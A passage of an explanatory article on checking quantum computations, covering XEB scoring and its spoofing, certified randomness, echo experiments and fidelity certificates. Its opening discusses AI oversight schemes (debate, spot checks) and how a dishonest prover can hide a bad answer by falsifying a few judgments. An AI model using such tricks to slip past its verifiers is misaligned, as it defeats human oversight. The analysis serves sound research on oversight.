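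The proof also rules out a weaker kind of secrecy, in which the buyer may learn some facts about the molecule but not enough to identify it. Adding a second prover to debate the first doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the other debater and the judge can pool what they learn, which puts them in the buyer's position. Spot checks can also leak the secret, because the verifier has to see the questions it checks.

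If the laboratory signs its results, the buyer can tell that they are genuine without asking the laboratory for them. The seller keeps the molecule, the results and the signatures private, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that they support the claim. The proof relies only on a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The laboratory still sees the molecule, so the seller has to trust it to keep the molecule secret. In the fitness-for-work example, this is a minor drawback, since the physician has to read the employee's records anyway and the employer learns only the conclusion.

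The impossibility proof assumes that the verifier has to spell out each question, but some physical tests don't require this. In the warhead protocol, for example, the inspector could compare objects without knowing their design.

### Which tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural condition when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every answer being right deserves little trust. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave it to future experiments to determine which realistic tasks qualify.

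The legal contract, an example from the work on doubly-efficient debate, suggests that some important tasks can tolerate very few wrong answers. Every passage of the contract has to be correct, so if one person judges each passage, a single false answer can hide a bad one. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and five people judge each, giving 5,000 answers. A prover can still hide a bad passage by falsifying three of its five answers, so the computation tolerates only two wrong answers. The tolerated fraction, ε, is then 2/5,000, or 0.0004, and the required 2/ε checks come to 5,000, one for every answer. Asking more people about each passage never brings the number of checks below 4,000. Having one person judge every passage directly would take only 1,000 judgments.

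Spot checks can still support the weaker claim that nearly all the passages are correct. That might be enough for a training signal, but probably not for someone about to sign the contract. In a similar example from *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken, and a single page could also determine the answer there.

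Tasks that combine many small pieces of evidence are better candidates, provided that the result isn't close. If 50.1% of a million compounds test positive, falsifying 1,000 results removes the majority. The verifier needs about 2,000 checks in that case, compared with 20 when 60% are positive.

Even a robust task needs a program that specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, as does the signature-based method. Nobody can write such a program for a task that people don't know how to do, and Chen and colleagues list how to check an AI system's work on such a task as an open problem.

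## Why can a quantum sample not be checked by drawing another?

A program for a quantum computer can specify every gate and need no outside information, yet nobody can re-derive a particular output. An ordinary random program repeats its output when it is given the same seed, but a quantum measurement has no seed to save and reuse. According to quantum mechanics, nothing that exists before the measurement determines which string will appear.

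Two perfect quantum computers that run the same circuit therefore give different strings. With 53 qubits there are 2⁵³ possible strings, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. If each machine ran a typical random circuit a million times, the chance that the two lists shared even one string would be about one in 4,500.

A single string also gives almost no evidence of whether the machine sampled correctly, even to a verifier who knows the ideal probability of every string. If the observed string's ideal probability is twice the average, it favours a perfect machine over a random guesser by only two to one. A string that the circuit could never produce would rule out a perfect machine, but large random circuits have practically no such strings.

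### Comparing whole distributions

A verifier would need far too many samples to compare the frequencies of the strings with their ideal probabilities. Suppose every string should be equally likely, but a faulty device secretly uses only half of them, chosen at random. A correct device could have returned any string the faulty one returns. The only sign of the fault is that repeats occur twice as often, and with n qubits it takes about √(2ⁿ) samples to see any repeats. That is about 95 million samples for 53 qubits and 10¹⁵ for 100 qubits. A machine that draws a million samples in 22 seconds would need nearly 800 years to collect the larger number.

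Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues (2018) proved in *Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"* that random quantum circuits have the same problem. They considered tests that accept a perfect device at least two thirds of the time, and reject a device at least two thirds of the time if its distribution is more than a fixed distance from the ideal one. For n qubits, the number of samples these tests need grows at least as fast as 2^(n/4), which doubles with every four extra qubits, even if the verifier has unlimited computing power and knows all the ideal probabilities.

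A quantum sample is hard to certify because the distribution is flat, meaning that every string is very unlikely. The standard arguments that an ordinary computer can't imitate these circuits, even approximately, rely on the same flatness.

Flat distributions don't always prevent a check. Shor's algorithm also produces strings from a very flat distribution, but an ordinary computer then turns them into factors, which anyone can check by multiplying them. The theorem applies only to verifiers who receive nothing but strings. Some protocols, described in a later section, avoid it by letting the verifier send queries to the device.

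### Scoring a random circuit

Experimenters settle for a weaker test of whether the strings that should be more likely do appear more often in a device's output. They usually apply it to *random circuit sampling*. A random circuit alternates layers of randomly chosen one-qubit gates with layers of two-qubit gates that link neighbouring qubits. The device measures all the qubits at the end. The task has no practical purpose in itself, but it is hard for ordinary computers and suits today's error-prone quantum computers.

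The score is called *linear cross-entropy benchmarking*, or XEB. The verifier calculates the ideal probability p(x) of each observed string x, averages these probabilities, and computes

XEB = 2ⁿ × (average of p(x)) − 1

Take two qubits whose four strings have ideal probabilities 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. A device that guesses uniformly returns each string a quarter of the time, so the average of p(x) is 1/4 and the score is 4 × 1/4 − 1 = 0. A perfect device returns the first string two thirds of the time, and each of the next two a sixth of the time. The average is then

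(2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 1/2

and the score is 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1.

Large random circuits give nearly the same two scores. Let z be a string's probability divided by the average probability, 1/2ⁿ. In a typical random circuit, the fraction of strings with a value above z is e⁻ᶻ, so about 37% of strings are more likely than average. A guesser picks one of these 37% of the time, while a perfect device does so 74% of the time, because it picks strings in proportion to z. The average value of z for its strings is

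∫ z² e⁻ᶻ dz = 2

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. Subtracting 1 gives a score of 1. A guesser's average is 1, which gives 0.

Real devices score in between. In a random circuit, a single error usually makes the output string no better than a guess, so a device that runs without error a fraction F of the time scores about F. Experimenters therefore use XEB to estimate *fidelity*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close the state a device produces is to the intended one.

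Google's 53-qubit Sycamore processor scored about 0.002 in 2019, which means that roughly 998 of every 1,000 runs went wrong. To tell such a score from zero, the verifier has to average over many strings. For N samples, the standard error is

√((1 + 2F − F²)/N)

which is close to 1/√N when F is small. With 250,000 samples it is 1/500, or 0.002, the same size as the score. A guesser would do at least as well about 16% of the time. Google collected 30 million samples from ten circuits, which reduced the standard error to 0.00018. The *Supplementary information* (2019) to Google's paper gives the score as 0.00224, about 12 standard errors above zero.

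### When nobody can compute the score

The score takes far fewer samples than comparing whole distributions, but the verifier has to simulate the circuit to get the ideal probabilities. If an ordinary computer can do this easily, the experiment doesn't show that the quantum computer is faster, and if an ordinary computer can't, nobody can compute the score.

Google's team got around this by scoring simplified circuits, which left out a few of the gates linking the two halves of the processor. These circuits were much easier to simulate but produced nearly as many errors. On circuits small enough to check both ways, the simplified circuit's score averaged 1.01 times the full circuit's, with a typical variation of 5%. The score of 0.00224 comes from simplified circuits, and the team inferred that the full circuits had about the same fidelity. Multiplying the measured success rates of the individual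 gates gave predictions within 10–20% of the scores on other simplified circuits.

This is good evidence if the device is run honestly and its errors behave the same way in all these circuits. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) objects that quality may fall faster than expected as circuits grow, and that a dishonest experimenter could simulate the results for the small circuits, which would then not show how the device performs on large ones.

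### High scores without faithful sampling

A device can earn a high score without sampling from the right distribution. In the two-qubit example, a device that always returned the most likely string would score 4 × 2/3 − 1 = 1.67, which is higher than a perfect device would score. For a random circuit on 53 qubits, the same strategy would score about 36. A verifier would notice one string repeated a million times, but a dishonest device can return a million different strings that are all fairly likely.

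A rough simulation is enough for this. Suppose a cheat calculates approximate probabilities with fidelity f for a large batch of strings and keeps only the fraction r with the highest calculated probabilities. According to *Classical Sampling of Random Quantum Circuits with Bounded Fidelity* (2021), the expected score is about −f ln r. With a fidelity of 0.0005, keeping the top 1% gives a score of 0.0005 × 4.6 = 0.0023, which matches Sycamore's score with about a quarter of its fidelity. The paper estimates that a single graphics processor could reach the score of Zuchongzhi, a 56-qubit Chinese machine, in a month.

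Cutting the circuit into pieces is faster still. In *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage*, Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues (2021) left out the gates between groups of qubits and simulated each group separately. This works because the scores of separate groups add up, while their fidelities multiply. Two groups that each have a score and a fidelity of 0.01 have a combined score of about 0.02 but a combined fidelity of 0.0001. The method took about a second on one graphics processor to reach 8% of Sycamore's score, and 12% and 2% of the scores of two Chinese experiments.

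These percentages are far too low for a successful forgery, but as the number of qubits grows and the error rate per gate stays the same, a real device's score falls quickly while the method's score generally rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that XEB is a fair estimate of fidelity for an honest device with independent errors, but can't certify a device that the verifier knows nothing about.

Aaronson and Gunn (2019), in *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking*, proved that no efficient ordinary program can fake high scores, provided that none can estimate the probability of a given string even slightly better than by always answering 1/2ⁿ. Gao and colleagues' results appear to contradict a version of this assumption for at least some circuits. Earlier, Barak, Chou and Gao (2020), in *Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking in Shallow Quantum Circuits*,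 had found an efficient way to get high scores on circuits with very few layers.

### Sycamore and the supercomputers

In *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor* (2019), Google reported that Sycamore took about 200 seconds to draw a million samples from one circuit, and estimated that a leading supercomputer would need about 10,000 years for the equivalent task. IBM replied within weeks that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days.

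The figure of 10,000 years assumed a particular way of simulating the circuit and did not rule out a faster one. Many later simulations represent each gate as a small table of numbers and combine the tables in an order chosen to keep the intermediate results small. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, recount how such methods cut the time to days on a small group of graphics processors, then to hours and to minutes. Eventually, an ordinary computer produced better samples than Sycamore's in less time.

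| Source of the figure | Machine | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Google's estimate, 2019 | Leading supercomputer | 10,000 years |
| IBM's estimate, 2019 | Leading supercomputer | 2.5 days |
| Later simulation | Chinese Sunway supercomputer, 41.9 million cores | 304 seconds |

The Sunway figure comes from *Quantum Technologies* (2026), which cautions that these simulations had different goals. IBM's plan, for instance, would have produced the amplitudes of all 2⁵³ strings, which is much more than a million samples. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) cites another simulation, which used 1,432 graphics processors to sample seven times as fast as Sycamore.

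Sycamore's errors made it easier to simulate, because a simulation only has to match the device's fidelity, and a low-fidelity simulation can skip most of the computation. *Quantum Advantage* (2026) notes that a fidelity of 0.1% reduces the computation by a factor of about 1,000. Google's estimate already included this reduction.

A verifier can also use the faster methods to compute the ideal probabilities of Sycamore's original samples, instead of relying on simplified circuits. This full check became practical only once ordinary computers could do the sampling task.

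### Larger experiments

Newer machines have moved well beyond Sycamore. Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, used a single formula to estimate how long the American supercomputer Frontier would need to draw a million samples of the same quality:

| Machine | Qubits | Fidelity | Estimated time on Frontier |
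|---|---|---|---|
| Google Sycamore (2019) | 53 | 0.002 | 11 days |
| Google Sycamore (later version) | 67 | 0.001 | 1,300 years |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0 | 83 | 0.00025 | 170 million years |
| Quantinuum H2 | 56 | 0.17 | 57 years |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 0.045 | 200 trillion years |
| IBM Nighthawk r2 | 78 | 0.00018 | 2.7 million years |

The estimates assume that Frontier has unlimited memory, which favours the supercomputer. But the formula counts the time for each probability separately, while a good simulation shares work between them. The Sunway run, on a faster machine and with a somewhat different goal, took minutes, about 3,000 times less than the 11 days the formula gives for that task. The same reduction would still leave about 900 years for the IBM experiment. Like Google's 2019 estimate, these are based on known methods, so a better method could lower them again.

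Sedrakyan and colleagues ran the IBM experiment on a processor that customers can rent online. Drawing a million samples took 22 seconds. Nobody can score those samples, because computing even one ideal probability would take the Frontier supercomputer about 1,500 years.

The team estimated the fidelity in two other ways. They split the processor into three or four separate patches of at most 26 qubits, simulated each patch and multiplied the results. They also ran *mirror circuits*, in which a random circuit is followed by its exact inverse. An error-free run returns the qubits to a known starting string, so this method needs no simulation. The two estimates agreed at every circuit length where the team compared them, but both come from circuits other than the one that produced the million samples.

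Even a verifier who knew all the ideal probabilities couldn't confirm the fidelity from those million samples, because the standard error is 0.001, more than five times the expected score of 0.00018. A score five standard errors above zero would take about 770 million samples, or nearly five hours of sampling at the same speed.

The team also tried to fake the score by cutting off weakly connected qubits. The best attempt reached about 0.00011, within a factor of two of the device's score. But this method would require exact samples from a circuit on the remaining 77 qubits, which would take about 3,000 times as much computation as simulating the experiment at its actual fidelity.

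### Certified randomness

Nobody can re-derive a quantum sample, which is an advantage for some purposes. A lottery that buys random numbers over the internet needs to know that nobody could have predicted them. The seller might have computed them from a seed a week earlier and shown them to a friend, and no statistical test of the numbers would reveal this. Nobody could have known the numbers in advance if they came from a fresh quantum measurement, so the lottery needs evidence that they came from one.

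Scott Aaronson and Shih-Han Hung proposed getting this evidence from random circuits. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, carried out a version of the idea with Quantinuum's 56-qubit H2-1 computer:

1. The client expands a random seed of 32 bits into thousands of circuits and sends them to the quantum computer in batches of 30 or 40.
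2. The quantum computer runs each circuit once and returns one string. The average time per string must be at most 2.2 seconds.
3. The client picks some of the circuits at random and computes the XEB score of their strings on supercomputers. The score must be at least 0.3.
4. If both tests succeed, the client feeds all the strings into an *extractor*, a function that condenses partly random data into a shorter string of nearly perfect random bits.

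The time limit is essential, because a simulation run from a known seed could earn a high score with strings that whoever ran it could predict. Simulating one of these circuits exactly would take all of Frontier about 100 seconds. In 2.2 seconds, Frontier could do about 2% of the work, enough for a fidelity of about 0.02. The client has no deadline, so it can spend days simulating the circuits to check the strings.

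The client collected 30,010 valid strings, averaging 2.154 seconds each, and checked 1,522 of them. The checked strings scored 0.32, about ten standard errors above zero. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* rejects certified randomness that relies on extrapolating from small circuits to large ones, but here the client scored a random selection of the actual circuits.

The check used four supercomputers with a combined speed of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, checking the 1,522 strings takes about 35 hours, while H2-1 produced them in less than an hour. Checking all 30,010 would have taken about four weeks.

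The strings contained about 1.7 million bits, but the client could certify only 71,313 bits of *entropy*, a measure of how many perfectly random bits one can extract from them. The figure is low because the calculation assumes a powerful cheat, with a perfect quantum computer and four times Frontier's computing power. Such a cheat would use the quantum computer as rarely as possible and simulate the other circuits. To pass the tests with a probability above one in a million, it would still need to take at least 1,297 of the strings from the quantum computer. Against a cheat with six times Frontier's power, the client could certify essentially nothing at the same level of confidence.

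The guarantee covers only cheats who answer each circuit with either an honest quantum sample or a simulation by the best methods known to the client. Liu and colleagues chose this model because they considered it realistic, and they left other strategies to future work. The client could also use any faster exact simulation that is discovered, which would offset the cheat's gain, but a faster approximate simulation might help only the cheat.

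The client also discarded about half of the circuits it sent, because their batches arrived late or failed. Those circuits didn't count towards the score, so a cheat could in principle have let difficult batches expire.

Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*, closed this gap by scoring late answers as zero. They also left a cheat much less time by having the client send the circuit to Quantinuum's Helios computer one layer at a time and reveal how to measure the qubits only at the end. An answer arrives about 30 milliseconds later on average, too soon for light to make a round trip to anywhere more than 4,500 kilometres away. The client used the supercomputer Aurora to check 11,961 strings from 64-qubit circuits and obtained a score of 0.586. The team also analysed a broader class of cheats, who can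 run any quantum computation instead of choosing between honest sampling and simulation.

Both experiments depend on circuits that are too hard to simulate before the deadline but easy enough to simulate afterwards. The client can't check a circuit as hard as IBM's 78-qubit one this way, and would need a circuit with some other check built in.

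## Can a quantum experiment be designed so that its output can be checked?

A verifier who receives strings from a random circuit can do little except score them, which requires simulating the circuit. Experimenters can instead choose a task whose output has some feature that is easier to test. Researchers have tried four such designs, and each requires the verifier to make a different assumption.

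| Output | Who can check it | What the verifier has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| An average over many runs | Anyone with a comparable quantum computer, or with a natural system that behaves the same way | The two systems don't share an error |
| Strings with a hidden pattern | Whoever built the circuit and kept the secret | Nobody can find the pattern with an ordinary computer |
| Strings from a circuit with built-in error checks | The laboratory that runs the machine | Errors behave the same way in an easy version of the circuit as in the hard one |
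| A string outside a secret set | Anyone who knows the set | The prover knows nothing about the set except what the quantum state tells it |

### Averages that another machine can repeat

Measuring one qubit gives 0 or 1 at random. If 0 counts as +1 and 1 as −1, the average over many runs approaches a fixed number, called an *expectation value*, which depends only on the circuit. Two correct machines produce different sequences of results but nearly the same average. After 10,000 runs, the standard error of each average is at most 0.01. A verifier with a second quantum computer can therefore re-derive the average.

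The difficulty is finding an average worth computing. Once a random circuit has thoroughly mixed its qubits, nearly every such average is close to zero, so a program that always answers "zero" does almost as well as a quantum computer. In *Quantum Echoes*, an experiment that Google published in October 2025, the machine gets a larger signal by running a circuit forwards and then backwards:

1. Set all the qubits to 0 and run a random circuit U.
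2. Disturb one qubit by flipping it. Call this operation B.
3. Run U in reverse, which physicists write as U†.
4. Measure a different qubit, and average the results over many runs.

Without the flip, the forward and backward runs cancel and the average is exactly 1. With the flip, the disturbance spreads through the qubits as the circuit runs backwards. The average is still 1 for a qubit that the disturbance hasn't reached, and about 0 in every circuit for a qubit deep inside the disturbed region. At the edge of the region, the average is around 1/2 and varies a lot from circuit to circuit, so Google's team measured there.

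Physicists call this average an *out-of-time-order correlator*. The hardest version goes through the whole sequence twice, with an operation M on the measured qubit in between. The final state, reading from right to left, is

U†BU · M · U†BU |00…0⟩

*Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2025) reports that the differences between circuits stayed above 0.01 for more than twenty rounds of gates with the backward run, but fell below 0.01 after nine rounds without it. Ordinary computers can often approximate the single echo with methods that use probabilities. These methods fail on the double echo because it depends on many positive and negative contributions, which reinforce or cancel each other.

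The largest double-echo experiment used 65 qubits and took 2.1 hours per circuit. The team estimated that the supercomputer Frontier would need about 3.2 years per circuit, or 13,000 times as long.

Nobody has computed the exact answers for these 65-qubit circuits, so the experiment's accuracy on them is extrapolated from smaller circuits. For 40-qubit circuits, where an exact calculation took three hours on a large cloud computer, the part of the signal that is hardest to simulate had a correlation of about 0.97 with the exact values. The best approximate classical method reached about 0.59. Accuracy fell slowly as the circuits grew, and the team projected a correlation between 0.88 and 0.94 for 65 qubits.

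A second quantum computer could test that projection, but none appears to have done so as of December 2026. The review *Quantum analogues of exponential sensitivity* (2026) describes single-echo measurements on several kinds of hardware, including a 10-qubit trapped-ion machine. For the higher-order versions, it cites one experiment, on superconducting processors like Google's.

Google defined quantum verifiability to mean that "the result can be repeated on our quantum computer" or on another of the same quality, according to its announcement as quoted in TechRepublic's *Google's Latest Quantum Experiment Moves from Hype to Proof*. The two checks differ because a repeat on the same chip would share any systematic fault in that chip. Google's team also multiplies the measured averages by a correction factor to compensate for errors, and only an independent machine or an exact calculation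 would reveal a mistake in that factor.

The claim that ordinary computers can't keep up is also provisional. IBM, D-Wave and Quantinuum each announced averages that seemed out of reach for classical computers, but other researchers then computed them classically. *A verifiable quantum advantage* (Mi and Kechedzhi, 2025) reports that Google's team spent about ten person-years trying nine classical methods on its own result. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (Bermejo, Villalonga and colleagues, 2026) tests another method, which had already overturned the IBM and D-Wave claims. On a single powerful cloud machine, the method failed to reproduce even 23-qubit echoes accurately, and the paper argues that the computing resources it needs grow exponentially with the width of the processor. This is good evidence against that method,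 though it comes from Google's own laboratory.

### Checking a quantum computer against a molecule

A natural system can replace the second quantum computer. Atomic nuclei in a molecule act as magnets that influence one another, and chemists can control them with radio pulses in a *nuclear magnetic resonance* (NMR) spectrometer. Suitable pulses make the nuclei evolve forwards and backwards, much like the qubits in Quantum Echoes.

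Zhang, Cortiñas and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes*, measured nuclear spin echoes in two molecules. They then simulated the echoes on Google's Willow chip for a range of possible molecular shapes and chose the shape that best fitted the measurements. For the distance between two neighbouring hydrogen atoms in toluene, the chip gave 2.44 ± 0.04 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and an earlier independent measurement had given 2.46 ± 0.01. For the angle between the two rings of a larger molecule, the chip gave 40° ± 3°, and an ordinary computer using the same kind of data gave 41.5° ± 0.2°. A different type of NMR measurement on a separate sample supported this angle.

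Here the chip was right but less precise than the ordinary computer, and Mi and Kechedzhi describe the demonstration as "not yet beyond classical". Larger molecules would be harder both to simulate and to check. To keep the circuits short, the team used an AI coding agent that compared its attempts with exact classical results, which won't exist for molecules that ordinary computers can't simulate. The circuits for the larger molecule in this demonstration needed at most 792 two-qubit gates, while a system of 50 nuclei would need between 100,000 and a million with straightforward methods.

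A mismatch with a molecule would also be harder to interpret than a mismatch between two quantum computers. Two computers can run the same circuit, but nobody knows exactly how the nuclei in a real molecule interact. If the echoes disagreed, the error could be in the chip, the spectrometer or the model of the molecule.

### Does a useful result have to be checkable?

In *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (2025), Babbush, King and colleagues argue that a quantum computation can't be useful unless somebody can check it efficiently. Suppose a client replaces the quantum computer's answer with a fake. If the fake works just as well, the client didn't need a quantum computer. If it works less well, the difference in performance is a way to check the answer. For example, when a quantum computer helps design a superconductor, a laboratory can make the material and test whether it has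 the predicted properties.

The best check is one that an ordinary computer can do. Babbush and colleagues at Google say that, at a minimum, another quantum computer must be able to confirm the answer. Quantum Echoes meets that requirement, but random circuit sampling doesn't.

Certified randomness is a difficult case for the argument, since a lottery could use predictable numbers for years without anyone noticing. Babbush and colleagues accept that it may be an exception and call their rule a guiding principle. Feedback from the real world can also come too late, as when a company builds a factory around a predicted material and only then learns whether the prediction was right.

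They also list 15 problems with easily generated examples that seem much harder for ordinary computers than for quantum ones. An ordinary computer can check the answers to twelve of them, including factoring. Checking the other three, including the echoes, requires a second quantum computer. But today's quantum computers are too small and error-prone to factor numbers that ordinary computers can't, so researchers have looked for easier tasks that an ordinary computer can still check.

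### Circuits with a planted secret

In 2008 Dan Shepherd and Michael Bremner proposed a test in which the verifier chooses a secret string s and builds a circuit that hides it, using only gates whose order doesn't matter. The prover receives the circuit, runs it many times and returns the output strings. The verifier then counts how many of those strings have an even number of 1s in the positions where s has a 1.

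If s is 0110, for instance, the string 1110 passes because it has two 1s in the marked positions, and 1010 fails because it has one. About 85% of the strings from a perfect quantum computer pass, compared with 50% of random strings. The best cheating method Shepherd and Bremner knew of reached 75%. With 1,000 strings, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so an ordinary computer can easily tell 85% from 75%.

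A cheat who finds s can write down strings and make 85% of them pass without simulating the circuit. In 2019 Gregory Kahanamoku-Meyer found a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover s from the circuit's description. Bremner and two colleagues redesigned the scheme in 2023 to block this attack, but David Gross and Dominik Hangleiter soon found other attacks, which recovered secrets from circuits with 300 qubits.

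The security of such a test depends on how well the designer has hidden the secret. Evidence that circuits of this type are generally hard to simulate doesn't help establish that security, because the circuits with secrets are specially chosen, and whatever makes them checkable may also reveal the secret.

A *peaked circuit* looks like a random circuit, but one output string, the peak, is much more likely than any other. The designer knows the peak in advance. Suppose the peak has a probability of 10%, and a noisy quantum computer runs without error 10% of the time. The peak then appears about ten times in 1,000 runs. With 56 qubits, hardly any other string would appear twice, so the prover can identify the peak without knowing it beforehand, and the verifier only has to compare the prover's string with the known peak.

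Random circuits almost never have such a peak, so the designer has to add it, and a cheating prover can look for traces of how it was added. Qiu and colleagues mention peaked circuits as one of the recent alternatives to random circuit sampling, but peaked circuits, like the earlier schemes, rest on an assumption about hidden structure. A correct peak is evidence about only one string, and the prover could have made up all the others it returned.

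### Built-in error checks

Checking a quantum computer's output is easier for a laboratory that trusts its own machine than for a client who trusts nobody. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* compares today's sampling experiments to the 1980s tests of Bell's inequality, which gave strong evidence that nature breaks a limit that any classical theory of a certain kind must obey, but left loopholes that later experiments closed. The paper recommends starting with honest but noisy devices, using circuits whose symmetries allow a check, and then moving on to providers who might cheat.

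Researchers at IBM and the University of Chicago have tried the first of these steps. They began with *Clifford gates*, which can entangle qubits strongly but which an ordinary computer can simulate quickly. A Clifford circuit can, for example, put two qubits into a state in which the strings 00 and 11 each have amplitude 1/√2. Measuring both qubits then always gives equal results. Physicists can also measure qubits in two other ways, which they label X and Y (the ordinary way is Z), and the results are again perfectly related. Write ⟨ZZ⟩ for the average product of the two results, counted as +1 or −1. The fidelity of the pair is

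F = (1 + ⟨XX⟩ − ⟨YY⟩ + ⟨ZZ⟩)/4

A perfect pair has averages of 1, −1 and 1, which gives F = 1. If noise reduces them to 0.9, −0.9 and 0.9, the fidelity is 0.925.

A Clifford state of 64 qubits has 2⁶⁴ such relations, but a random sample is enough to estimate the average. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested 80 relations, with 250,000 runs for each. This estimate doesn't require simulating a hard circuit or assuming what kind of noise the gates produce.

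To make the circuit hard to simulate, they added *T gates*, each of which rotates the amplitude of 1 by an eighth of a turn relative to that of 0. One family of classical methods splits a circuit with t of these gates into many Clifford pieces, and researchers conjecture that it needs at least about 2^(0.228t) of them. For 314 T gates that is more than 10²¹ pieces. But with T gates in the circuit, the team could no longer measure the fidelity directly, so they carried the result over from the easy circuit:

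1. They arranged 64 qubits in a ring, ran a Clifford circuit with 73 layers of two-qubit gates, and used 12 extra qubits as alarms that react to most faults. They kept only the runs without an alarm, about one in 2,600.
2. They measured the fidelity of these runs, which was 0.38.
3. They added 314 T gates, but only in places where the alarms don't react to them.
4. They ran the new circuit and again kept only the runs without an alarm.

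Because the T gates don't affect the alarms, exactly the same faults escape detection in both circuits. Most undetected faults spoil the output of either circuit, and the measured 0.38 already takes these into account. A few faults are harmless in the easy circuit. Flipping both qubits of the pair above, for example, swaps 00 and 11 and leaves the state as it was. With T gates present, the same fault may do damage. The fidelity can therefore fall by at most the share of harmless faults:

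F(hard) ≥ F(easy) − P(harmless fault, given no alarm)

Simulating random faults in the Clifford circuit, which is easy, gave a share of about 0.01. Allowing for statistical error in both numbers, Martiel and colleagues put the fidelity of the hard circuit at at least 0.349, with 95% confidence. The machine produced 1,389 accepted strings in 14.5 minutes.

### What the certificate assumes

The bound is valid only if the same faults occur with the same probabilities in both circuits, so the T gates must add no errors. This is plausible on IBM's machine, because the control software carries out a T gate by adjusting later pulses rather than sending an extra one. The alarms also went off equally often with and without T gates. The team mixed runs of both circuits over five hours so that slow changes in the hardware would not favour one of them.

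The argument also treats each fault as a random choice among a few standard errors. Real errors can be more complicated, so the team randomly varied the gates from run to run so that other errors average out to standard ones. The argument allows faults to be strong, uneven across the chip and related to one another, all of which can make the usual XEB estimates wrong. In circuits with only 5 or 75 T gates, where the fidelity can still be estimated in other ways, the results agreed with the bound.

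The certificate is useful only to people who control the machine or trust those who do. A client who receives only the 1,389 strings can't rely on it, because a dishonest provider could run the easy circuit properly, report its fidelity truthfully, and make up the strings for the hard one.

### The classical reproduction

IBM and the University of Chicago first announced this kind of result on July 30, 2026, for a circuit with 70 qubits and 468 T gates, and said the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era". The qubits formed a line, and other researchers soon used this layout to compute the exact probabilities of all the strings the machine had produced. Their calculation took about 159 GPU-hours and confirmed the experimenters' fidelity estimate. The experimenters then joined the ends of the line to make a ring, and posted the 64-qubit circuit with 314 T gates.

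In November 2026 Qiu and colleagues sampled from that circuit too, using eight GPUs:

| | IBM's machine | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Strings | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| Time | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |
| Fidelity, with 95% confidence | at least 0.349 | at least 0.908 |
| XEB score | 0.390 ± 0.034 | 1.009 ± 0.038 |

Their program picks the first 44 bits of each string uniformly at random. It then computes the amplitudes of all 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of completing the string and draws the last 20 bits with the correct probabilities. This would be exact if every 44-bit beginning were equally likely. To measure the deviation from this, they chose 64 of the strings before the run and recomputed their amplitudes more precisely. So few checks could not have proved a fidelity above 0.911 even for a perfect sampler, so the true figure is probably much closer to 1.

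The calculation refuted the claim that ordinary computers couldn't do the task, but it supported the certificate. With the ideal probabilities, researchers could score the strings from IBM's machine directly, and the score of 0.390 is above the certified minimum of 0.349.

Qiu and colleagues also sampled from an earlier 70-qubit circuit, which had no T gates and was supposed to be hard to simulate because of an unusual final measurement. The experimenters had estimated that a classical computer might need up to 10²⁵ seconds, but the GPUs took 21 minutes. The circuit entangles its qubits so strongly that 35 of the output bits are uniformly random, and the other 35 follow from a list of 2³⁵ amplitudes that fits in the memory of two GPUs.

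### Did the checks make the circuit easy?

In the 64-qubit circuit, the rule for placing T gates helped the classical program. A T gate is allowed only where the alarms would miss a particular kind of fault, so alarms that catch nearly everything leave few places for T gates. Each alarm signals at the end of the circuit and covers more of the circuit the further back one traces the faults that would trigger it, so the gaps are mostly near the end. Of the 314 T gates, 278 were in the last ten of the 73 layers, and only one was in the first 50.

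Late T gates do little to slow a simulation, because they have few layers left in which to affect other qubits. To test this, Qiu and colleagues moved 36 of the T gates to random places in the first half of the circuit, ignoring the alarms. The largest table their method has to store grew from about 2³⁹ entries to 2⁵⁴, more than 30,000 times as many.

Qiu and colleagues give counterexamples to the idea that better checks always make a circuit easier to simulate. Different sets of alarms for the same circuit can leave different numbers of places for T gates, so the number of alarms alone doesn't determine how easy the circuit is to simulate. Some circuits allow any number of T gates without lowering the certified fidelity. Qiu and colleagues also generated random circuits with alarms, and found that early T gates became impossible only when the circuit had clearly more layers than qubits.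 In 64-qubit circuits with 64 layers, the alarms left 6% of the early places open, but T gates in those places could still make a simulation much harder.

The experimenters have since posted a revised circuit with 35 T gates in its first half. The best plan Qiu and colleagues found for simulating it would need a table of 2⁶¹ entries, far beyond their hardware, though another classical method might not need such a large table. The revised circuit has 7 alarms instead of 12, and its certified fidelity is 0.162 instead of 0.349. These results suggest a trade-off between difficulty of simulation and certified fidelity, but two circuits are too few to establish one.

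### Naming a string outside a set

*Complement sampling*, which researchers ran on a Quantinuum machine in 2026, has a classical limit that no better algorithm can overcome. The verifier chooses a secret set S containing half of all n-bit strings, and the prover has to name a string outside S. A classical prover receives randomly chosen members of S, while a quantum prover receives a single quantum state in which every member of S has the same amplitude and every other string has amplitude zero.

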